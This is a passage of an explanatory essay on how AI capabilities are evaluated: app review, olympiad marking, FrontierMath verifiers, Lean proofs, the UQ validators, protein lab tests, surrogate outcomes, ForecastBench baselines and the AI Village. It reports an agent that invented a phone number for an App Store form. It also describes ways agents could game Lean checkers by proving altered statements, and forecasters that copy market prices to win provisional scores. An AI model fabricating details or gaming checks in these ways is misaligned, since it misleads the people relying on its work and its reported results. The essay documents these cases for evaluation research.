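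People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a scaffold crash. Apple, for example, blocks software from answering its two-factor login prompts. The agent itself caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. After asking for help, it found another key on the computer and carried on.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for a form instead of asking for a real one. Apple's review didn't catch this. Kapoor and colleagues think their own instructions may have encouraged it by giving the agent a reason to avoid asking for help. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page screenshot has visible formatting errors.

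Apple's approval is good evidence of what the experiment was meant to measure, because an agent that couldn't handle the forms wouldn't have got the app approved. It is weak evidence of the app's quality and no evidence of the agent's honesty. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

### Judges and referees

Olympiad judges read submissions much more closely. In 2025, coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked an entry from Google DeepMind and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score, but its marks came from three former medalists, not from the contest. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes these results as matching the world's best high-school students. Unlike Apple's approval, an Olympiad score allows this comparison, because hundreds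 of students sat the same papers under the same marking scheme.

Referees at journals and conferences have no marking scheme, since a research paper is supposed to contain something new. In 2025, Sakana AI sent three AI-written papers to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the organizers' agreement. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned. The bar was fairly low, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does.

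The First Proof project recruited its own referees. Its problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them but had never published the solutions. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems. According to Epoch AI, 30 experts then reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind. The referees assessed novelty, writing and citations as well as correctness, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

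Each submission had two or three referees, so the round needed between 78 and 117 reports. The organizers would have to find that much expert time again for every new group of AI systems.

### What acceptance certifies, and who pays for it

The value of an acceptance depends on how often reviewers accept bad work and on how much of the submitted work is bad. Suppose a journal accepts 80% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. If half of all submissions are sound, 89% of accepted papers are sound. If an influx of AI-written papers reduces the share of sound submissions to 5%, only 30% of accepted papers are sound, even though the referees are as careful as before.

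The App Store experiment suggests that submissions could become cheap. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, but it could be reused for any number of apps, and each further app would cost about $25 to build and submit. Paying people to review the apps doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's reviews already appear to have slowed, possibly because more developers use coding agents. They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid adding to the queue, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing their results.

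Submitting one simple app probably did little harm, but a benchmark that submitted hundreds of apps or papers would use the time of reviewers who never agreed to take part and delay everyone else in the queue. Designers can ask for permission or recruit referees, but people who know they are judging AI work may read it differently.

### Open problems with a checking program

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems whose solutions a program can check, as carefully on the thousandth submission as on the first. Working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and three mathematicians on an editorial board rate how much a solution would matter on four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Even at the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. A breakthrough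 would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Each problem also needs its own checking program, or verifier, so problems usually ask for an object instead of an argument. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular set of symmetries, known as M23. Mathematicians believed such a polynomial existed, but no known technique, including large computer searches, could find one. A program can quickly test whether any candidate has the required symmetries.

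Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test infinitely many cases. For these problems, the verifier takes an algorithm as the answer and tries it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search. An algorithm that passes is very likely to be a general solution, but someone still has to prove it.

Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* reports on one such problem, which asked for a compact description of the symmetries of a number system called the 2-adic numbers. The verifier accepted an answer from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and another from GPT-5.5 Pro two weeks later. In early July, Epoch AI thought both were probably right, but nobody had yet shown that an AI could prove it. David Roe, the mathematician who had proposed the problem, then worked on a proof with David Turturean, who had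 obtained the GPT-5.5 Pro answer. Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by AI.

The collection started with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's change log for August and September also lists the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI and the M23 polynomial as solved by humans, although the human team had used AI too. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems. Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score, because it retires a problem once anyone has solved it, and a later model could look up the answer. The collection can therefore show that AI has reached a certain level, but it can't rank models.

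Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, but in July it removed two problems, including a question about knots from the "breakthrough" level, because their verifiers could not reliably recognize a correct solution. In September, it removed another because any counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't show that no such object exists. A model may therefore fail because the object it was asked to find doesn't exist. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 5 to 20 of the 50 problems (10% to 40%) have no solution that the verifiers could accept.

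The need for a verifier also narrows the subject matter. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and the collection leans toward combinatorics and number theory. When it launched the pilot, Epoch AI warned that AI might be unusually good at problems that a program can check.

### Formal proofs

FrontierMath Erdős covers more of mathematics because its solutions are machine-checkable proofs written in the programming language Lean. A model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture.

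An agent might try to cheat by proving an easier theorem that looks similar, or by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Epoch AI keeps a trusted copy of each statement in a separate container that the agent can't reach. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

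In the official run, five models each had one attempt at the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, for $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000 in total, or $10,000 per solution. It settled three more in extra attempts with larger budgets, but by then the total cost had passed $220,000.

OpenAI released many of the other solutions that arrived by late October in a large set of proofs, which Epoch AI lists separately from its own runs.

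A model that fails may have found an argument but been unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument needs. The score therefore measures skill at formalization as well as skill at mathematics, and Epoch AI thinks it may substantially understate the model's mathematical skill.

Lean also checks only the statement it is given. If that statement differs from the question mathematicians asked, a correct proof answers the wrong question. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom read each of the 18 automatically translated statements. Checking a large collection this way takes much more work. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which is around 156 formal statements. Four days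 after the release, nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems.

### How important, and how hard?

A proof checker doesn't measure a theorem's importance. Binder contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with Claude solved in November 2026, with ten Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is arguably the most famous problem in mathematics, while Binder describes the other ten as very obscure. The checker would accept a correct Lean proof of any of these results in the same way.

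People therefore have to judge importance, and they disagree. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures and calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favorite topic of his. Bloom also says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that he expects every mathematician to find some problems in the other collection that they wouldn't have included.

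Opinions about how notable a problem is can also change after a solution appears. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports on a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had tried several times to solve it and had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal. After AI solved it, he still planned to publish the solution. But in July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it had decided the problem wasn't notable enough.

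That decision may have been right, since the conjecture dated only from 2019. But if people think less of problems once AI has solved them, a collection will always seem to show that AI can't do anything important. Epoch AI had tried to prevent this by having mathematicians rate each problem in advance, and by choosing the lower level when in doubt.

Difficulty is even harder to judge in advance. On an ordinary exam, designers can see what share of people get a question right. For an open problem that share is zero, whether the solution needs a new theory or a few days with a technique nobody thought to try. When Epoch AI asked contributors how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success, the shortest estimate was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years. The contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

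The extra attempts at the Erdős conjectures show how much difficulty can vary within a single collection, and nobody could have predicted which conjectures would be easier. Bloom had picked all 68 because they seemed to be among the hardest and most interesting still open. GPT-6 Astra settled one of them, a question about coloring infinite networks, in six attempts out of six, and one of those attempts cost only $47. It settled two others in one attempt out of three. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures, and none succeeded. One of the disproved conjectures dates from 1931, and the cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405.

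Failures are informative, but developers rarely publish them in full. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Without the total number of problems, readers couldn't judge how reliable the model was. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of September. Buyers must tell Epoch AI about any success, but its published conditions don't mention failures.

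### Questions with no program to check them

Most unsolved questions can't be stated in Lean, and no simple program can check their answers. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions for *UQ*, mostly scientific, from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites. Some are less scholarly, such as requests to identify a science-fiction book from part of its plot.

The selection started with about 3 million unanswered questions. Simple rules kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had enough views and votes. AI models then removed questions that were vague or seemed easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. This process can't fully separate hard questions from neglected ones, because a question may go unanswered for years if the few people who know the answer never see it.

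Nie and colleagues used AI models as validators to screen answers. The main validator, which used OpenAI's o3, tried to reconstruct the question from the answer, then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. Each check ran three times, and an answer had to pass every time.

Checking answers is easier than finding them here too, but by less than it might seem. On a set of very hard exam questions with known answers, o3 got only 20% right, but it was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. Most of those answers were wrong, so a judge could do well by rejecting nearly everything. The published percentages work out to 65 correct answers among 500. The most precise validator, which combined two models, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, while a validator that rejected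 all 500 would have been right 87% of the time.

A validator that cuts 500 answers to 40 saves experts a lot of reading, but its approval can't be the final verdict. The o3 validator passed answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. People checked 91 of these and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. On the exam questions, 31% of the answers it passed were correct. A drop like this is likely whenever the questions get harder, because there are fewer correct answers to find. The validator also failed to detect that many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist.

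The validators also could not rank models reliably. When Nie and colleagues tried six of them on the exam questions, the ranking changed erratically from one validator to the next, and several models came first under at least one. Simple validators tended to overrate answers from their own model or from other models by the same developer.

The public leaderboard therefore ranks models by the number of answers that people have confirmed. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* puts o3 Pro first, with four confirmed answers. GPT-5's answers passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model's, but none has been confirmed, and the model ranks sixth. This could mean that its answers were wrong or that nobody has checked them. The test has no answer key but still needs experts, who have to check many answers, most of them wrong.

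### Proteins in the laboratory

For some designs, the only convincing check is to make them and see whether they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports such a test. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes, and chose which candidates to test.

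OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the protein designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Nobody had a list of correct proteins beforehand, and whether a protein bound did not depend on how persuasively it was described.

Results varied widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successful designs for the five targets. If each target had about the same number of designs, the success rates ranged from less than 2% to about 28%. OpenAI could have got a much higher or lower overall figure by choosing other targets.

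This also makes it hard to compare the result with earlier work. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a success rate of 19%, but that figure is comparable with 10.9% only if the targets were similarly hard and both laboratories counted the same strength of binding as a success. A fairer test would send both models' designs for the same targets to one laboratory. It could also include shapes from a much weaker model, with the same specialized models supplying the sequences and choosing the candidates. Without the weaker model's results, it's unclear how much of the 10.9% was due to GPT-6.2.

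In a second experiment, OpenAI's models wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 70% bound to the target. Of 272 redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 66% still bound. These rates are much higher partly because the models started from molecules that already worked. A program that returned the original sequence unchanged would do even better, so the rates mean little unless we know how much of each sequence the models changed.

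Computer checks of protein designs are much cheaper than lab tests, but their accuracy depends on how well software predicts a protein's structure. On one benchmark that uses such checks, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that this result still needs to be confirmed in the lab.

The laboratory result is limited too because, as oaoage points out, binding is only one step, and tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that binds its target may also bind many others, or fall apart before doing anything useful in the body.

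## What can stand in for an outcome that takes years to arrive?

A laboratory can quickly find out whether a protein binds to its target, but it takes years to learn whether the protein makes a useful medicine. Much of the work people give to AI also takes years to judge. A tutor's lessons should still help a student several years later, and a business strategy may take just as long to produce results.

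AI models are replaced long before an outcome that takes years can arrive. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a business to run, and by the end of November Andon Labs was testing GPT-6.2 Astra in a three-day contest. Designers who waited three years for each result would be grading models that nobody used anymore. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact*, by Guo, Murthy and colleagues, reports that David Rein, one of the creators of GPQA, told a Stanford conference in April 2026 that measures of real-world impact often lag and are hard to interpret.

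Designers can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Cancer researchers use tumor size in place of survival, and education researchers use test scores in place of adult earnings.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a good surrogate should meet. Suppose researchers give an AI tutor to a random half of students, test everyone after one term, and want to know how the students will do on a final exam three years later. The term test meets Prentice's condition if, among students with the same term score, those who had the tutor do just as well on the final exam as those who didn't.

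Let W be 1 for students with the tutor and 0 for the others. Let S be the early measurements, X whatever the researchers knew about the students beforehand, and Y the late outcome. The condition is

W ⊥ Y | S, X,

which means that W and Y are independent once S and X are known.

A strong correlation between early and late results isn't enough to let the early result stand in for the late one. Good students tend to do well on both the term test and the final exam, so the scores can correlate even if the tutor affects the final exam in a way the term test doesn't measure.

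### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two sets of data. The first comes from the experiment, where they know who got the treatment and have the early measurements, but not the late outcome. The second consists of other records that include the early measurements and the late outcome, but not who got the treatment. From these records they estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measurements:

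μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is called the surrogate index. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment. In a randomized trial, the difference between the two groups' average index values is the estimated long-term effect.

For example, suppose the records of past students give this formula:

predicted final exam = 20 + 0.5 × term score + 4 × weekly hours of independent study.

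In the trial, the tutor raises term scores by 6 points but cuts independent study by half an hour a week. The estimated effect on the final exam is

0.5 × 6 + 4 × (−0.5) = 1 point.

Now suppose the tutor also makes students worse at noticing their own mistakes, which neither measurement detects, and that this lowers their final exam scores by 3 points. The true effect is 1 − 3 = −2 points, so a school that relied on the index would adopt a tutor that harms students. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

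The method depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: apart from the treatment, the treated and untreated groups are comparable. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. This is Prentice's condition.
- Comparability: the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

Comparability is doubtful for an AI tutor if the older records come from students who had no chatbot. Surrogacy is even harder to check. Athey and colleagues point out that the data can't be used to test this assumption when one dataset lacks the late outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Testing it requires a study that records both the treatment and the late outcome.

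An early measurement can be an excellent predictor of a later outcome and still give the wrong estimate of a treatment's long-term effect. The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts* gives the example of a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Suppose that out of 100 women, 30 would always work, 20 would work only with the subsidy, and 50 would never work. The subsidy raises employment at age 23 from 30 women to 50. In older records, women who worked at 23 were still working at 30, so the index predicts 20 extra jobs at that age. But the 20 women stop working when the subsidy ends, so the long-term effect is zero.

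The method assumes that it doesn't matter how someone reached the early result. A student who scores 80% with a chatbot's help may know much less than past students who scored 80% alone.

The older records can also make studying look more useful than it is. Motivated students may study more and also do better later for other reasons, in which case the formula counts some of the effect of motivation as an effect of studying. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes make the estimated long-term effects too large.

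### Checks against the real outcome

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-assistance program in California. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the program in four places and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. They kept the long-term results from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego but ignored who had been in the program there.

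In Riverside, six quarters of early data were enough to closely estimate the long-term effect. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-term data, because the index leaves out later changes in people's lives that are unrelated to the early measurements. The World Bank article, which describes an earlier version of the test, reports a nine-year effect on employment of 6.4 percentage points. It also reports that a single quarter of employment data did not work well, because movements in and out of work also help predict later employment.

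Surrogates did less well in a broader check. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared surrogate estimates with the real results of nine long-running trials in developing countries. On average, the surrogates underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers blame missing surrogates and errors in the prediction formula, which in these trials apparently outweighed any exaggeration from hidden common causes. They didn't find that more accurate formulas were less biased, so a designer can't judge a surrogate by how well it predicts late outcomes in old records.

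The surrogate estimates were also more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the real outcomes. Whether this makes up for the bias depends on the size of the trial. Suppose the real outcomes would give a standard error of 0.10. The surrogate's standard error is then 0.052, and its typical error, including the bias, is

√(0.05² + 0.052²) ≈ 0.072,

which is better than 0.10. In a larger trial with a standard error of 0.04, the surrogate's typical error is about 0.054, which is worse. Its 95% interval would then miss the true effect about two-thirds of the time, because the interval allows for chance but not for bias.

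Bernard and colleagues suggest treating surrogate estimates as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That fits the average of their nine trials but would be dangerous as a general rule.

### When the early sign points the wrong way

In the 1980s, doctors often gave drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, so the treatment was a success by the early measurement.

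Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors were counting as a surrogate for survival, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms. The surrogate didn't capture that effect on survival, so it failed Prentice's condition.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, describes a less serious case at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A fault in an experiment gave some users very poor search results, yet those users searched over 10% more, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad.

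The number of searches depends on how often people visit and how many searches they need per visit. Someone who visits ten times a month and makes 2 searches each time makes 20 in total. If bad results raise this to 2.2 searches per visit, the total rises to 22. If the person then gets frustrated and visits only nine times, it falls to 19.8. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend counting visits per user instead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Bing deliberately made its results less relevant in another experiment, users worked harder to refine their searches and gradually came back less often.

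Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that long-term results rarely reverse short-term ones. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is an early measurement of the same outcome they wanted to predict.

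The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the biggest effect came from no longer filtering out clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

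These exceptions seem more relevant to chatbots than the average Netflix experiment. Like clickbait, a flattering answer can please someone today and make them trust the product less later. The reassuring figures also cover fairly short periods, and two months of data can't show what happens after two years. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, and that companies tend to stop experiments with obviously bad early results and so rarely learn whether those results would have reversed.

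An early result can also have the right sign but the wrong size. Participants reported that when a social media site changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, a one-week test catches only

1 − 2^(−7/30) ≈ 15%

of it. A designer who knows this can scale up the early figure, as long as the next change follows the same curve.

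### Practicing math with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested what students learn when AI helps them practice. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey took part. The study covered about 15% of the math curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

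Some students practiced with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions designed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. Afterwards, all the students took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
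| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no harm |

These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 30 points on both tests, the GPT Base group would average about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. The GPT Tutor group would average 68 in practice and about 30 on the exam.

Practice grades therefore failed as a surrogate for learning. Both AI groups earned much higher practice grades than the students who had no AI, but neither group did better on the exam and one did clearly worse. The GPT Tutor group did outscore the GPT Base group on both practice and the exam, so a designer who compared only the two chatbots, without the group that had no AI, might have concluded that practice grades were a good guide.

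Hamsa Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to students using GPT Base as a "crutch". Students with the same practice grade could know very different amounts, depending on how much of the work the chatbot had done. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the difference in instructions alone changed the relationship between practice and exam grades. A newer model could change it again, in either direction.

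The exam was itself a surrogate, because students took it soon after practicing. It measured what they could do without help that day, and by the end of the year they might have caught up or fallen further behind.

Studies with later outcomes have reached different results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd describes, raises the same concern about students who let AI do their thinking. But at the Stanford conference, Emma Brunskill reported a benefit from MAP Accelerator, a math practice program, using data that covered several school years. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the talk, math scores rose even though students used the program very little on average. Her nonrandomized analysis substituted classmates' use of the program for each student's own, and checked the method on reading scores, which a math program shouldn't affect. The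 two results don't contradict each other, because a practice program that makes students solve problems themselves is very different from a chatbot that gives them the answers.

Effects can also fade, as the AI's advantage in fundraising did within months in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

### How ForecastBench handles the wait

For each dataset question on ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and three, five and ten years ahead. A system that enters in December 2026 won't have a complete score until December 2036.

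The institute therefore publishes results in stages. It makes each team's forecasts public one day after submission, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, so nobody can quietly change them later. A system joins a preliminary ranking once 225 of its dataset forecasts have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. It enters the main ranking after 50 days, so GPT-5, which first took part on August 31, 2025, was due to appear there on October 20.

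The Forecasting Research Institute chose 50 days because its analysis showed that it needed about that much data to estimate performance reliably. In July 2026, the institute also said its stability analysis suggested that the preliminary results were robust.

Early rankings can be unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking, but three had dropped below them by April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment called the early result noise.

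Both could be right, because a ranking can keep nearly the same order from month to month while a few entries close to the superforecasters' score move above or below it. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking. The March results showed the direction of progress correctly, although they were a poor guide to which models had passed the superforecasters.

Even the 50-day ranking covers only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts, two of the eight time spans, because the others haven't come due. It therefore uses accuracy over a month as a surrogate for accuracy over years. A forecaster who is good at extending last month's trend may be much worse at predicting when it will end. The stability analysis can't yet have tested the surrogate over ten years, because ForecastBench only started in 2024.

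ForecastBench's original provisional scores for unresolved market questions were also a surrogate that was easy to exploit. They were the squared difference between a forecast and the current market price. Houtan Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT-4.5 copied market prices, its forecasts typically differed from them by only half a percentage point. If the price hadn't moved since, such a forecast would have had an almost perfect provisional score of 0.005² = 0.000025, even though copying a price doesn't show that a model can forecast.

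### What a designer can do

A designer can score everyone early and follow some participants for longer. Sigerson and colleagues say even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate. The designer should choose these participants at random and in advance, because following only the people who did well, or who are easy to reach, could hide an early effect that later reverses.

A small follow-up can detect only large errors. Suppose a tutoring trial has 1,000 students in two equal groups, and the researchers follow 100 students from each group for two years. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for all 1,000 students. This follow-up could reveal a tutor that does serious harm, but it would be much too small to detect the bias of 0.05 that Bernard and colleagues found.

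Early scores are still worth publishing if the designer labels them as provisional and states what they cover, for example "accuracy on questions up to 30 days ahead" rather than "forecasting accuracy". The designer should also record the surrogate's prediction of the late outcome. When the late result arrives, anyone can see how far off the prediction was, and the designer can correct the scores of older models, even if nobody uses them anymore.

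A surrogate needs retesting whenever the models change. Sigerson and colleagues found that surrogates work well only for experiments similar to the ones used to build them, and that they become outdated. Surrogates can also fail once people start treating them as targets. For example, if users who are active after seven days tend to stay for months, a company can send everyone a notification on the seventh day. That raises seven-day activity without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

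For a tutor, researchers could run a new check by repeating the comparison from the Turkish school. They would let students practice with the old model, the new model or no AI, then test them all without help. If students with the same practice grade do worse on the exam after using the new model, the old formula no longer applies.

Companies with many past experiments can also estimate how early effects turn into late ones, but chance can create a false pattern. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late figures will both be high even when the treatment did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy in which researchers randomly split each experiment's participants in half, then compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. This helps because the true effects are the same in both halves, while chance differences in one half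 are unrelated to those in the other.

This approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the index, so an index with six measurements needs at least six experiments. Few AI developers are likely to have that many experiments lasting several years, and the earliest would have tested models very different from the current ones.

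## How much of the result is the agent's own doing?

Most tests of AI agents lack the comparison groups that the trials of AI tutors and heart drugs had, so they can't measure the quantity of interest:

effect of the agent = outcome with the agent − outcome without it.

Sales alone don't show how much an agent contributed. Suppose a campus shop sells 40 mugs in a week while an agent runs it. If regular customers would have bought 35 mugs from an unattended shelf, the agent's effect is 5 mugs. If they would have bought 50, but the agent put some of them off by repeatedly changing the price, its effect is −10.

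### Do-nothing baselines and skill scores

A do-nothing baseline is the score of a policy that takes no action or only copies its input. In Andon Labs' profit contest, which GPT-6.2 Astra won without making a sale, the baseline was the $1,000 that each business started with. For a forecaster who can see a market price, the baseline is the score from repeating that price.

A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

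skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score).

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the skill score of a forecaster with Brier score B is 1 − B/B_ref. On market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.0830/0.1003, or about 0.17. This means the superforecasters' Brier score was about 17% lower than the market's. A skill score of 0 means no improvement over the reference, and a negative score means the reference did better.

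There is no perfect score for money raised, but the formula can use a skilled person's result instead. Suppose a donation page would bring in $300 with no promotion, an agent raises $500 and an experienced fundraiser raises $1,300. The agent's skill score is (500 − 300)/(1,300 − 300) = 0.2. Dividing the agent's total by the fundraiser's would make the agent look 38% as good, because both totals include the $300 that would have come in anyway.

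Skill scores become erratic when the reference forecast is almost perfect. If a market has a Brier score of 0.002 and a forecaster has 0.004, both are excellent, yet the forecaster's skill score is −1.

### The copier line

In August 2026, Dominus calculated a do-nothing baseline for ForecastBench's market questions. Each question's prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A forecaster who returned this price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, which Dominus calls the copier line.

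The line follows from the benchmark's own difficulty adjustment, under which anyone who submitted the market's price on the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. With an average difficulty of 0.076935, this corresponds to an index of

(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26.

The price in the prompt is older and less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Adding the difference (0.007594 before rounding) gives

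(1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) × 100 = 70.93.

The superforecasters were 4.7 points above this line, and Cassi's system was 5.7 points above it. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) were on or below it, so a program that simply returned the price would have matched or beaten them. A system with a search tool might have looked up the price on the due date. For such a system, 72.26 is the fairer line, and 239 entries (88%) were on or below that.

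The institute ran ForecastBench's own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of about 16 points. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, the models would have done better by copying it unchanged, and their skill score relative to copying is about −0.20. Someone who saw only the 68.1 might mistake them for decent forecasters.

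Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was demonstrably better, after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%.

These tests used the due-date price, which is harder to beat than the price in the prompt, so the count of 442 somewhat overstates how many entries did worse than they would have by copying the price in the prompt. Entries also often had little room to improve on the market, because the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100% on half the market questions.

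This is all consistent with the institute's claim that AI has likely reached parity with superforecasters. The institute tested whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters, while Dominus tested whether either is more accurate than the market. If two forecasters both submitted the market price as their forecast, they would tie, and neither would have added anything to it. The superforecasters also had the market price, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

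An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that it copied the price, since it could have reached some of those forecasts independently. Either way, its skill over the market on those questions is near zero.

Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't judge the analysis by its author's record. But the code and data are public, so anyone can recompute the figures. The institute had itself disclosed the advantage of seeing the price, and it publishes a separate leaderboard without the models that were given the price.

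### The AI Village

Dominus could calculate the result of copying the market price because that price existed before anyone made a forecast. But when an agent raises money or organizes a party, nobody can observe what would have happened that month without the agent. The AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, has had this problem with nearly every goal.

The AI Village began in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours every weekday. Binksmith describes the setup in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own Linux computer, an internet connection and a Google account. The agents share a group chat, and the public can watch them work. An agent receives a screenshot, chooses one action, such as clicking or sending a message, and receives a new screenshot. After about 40 actions, it writes notes on what to remember and starts a new session with those notes.

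AI Village's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the results of 19 models working on 16 goals between April and December 2025. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours. The table lists the main results.

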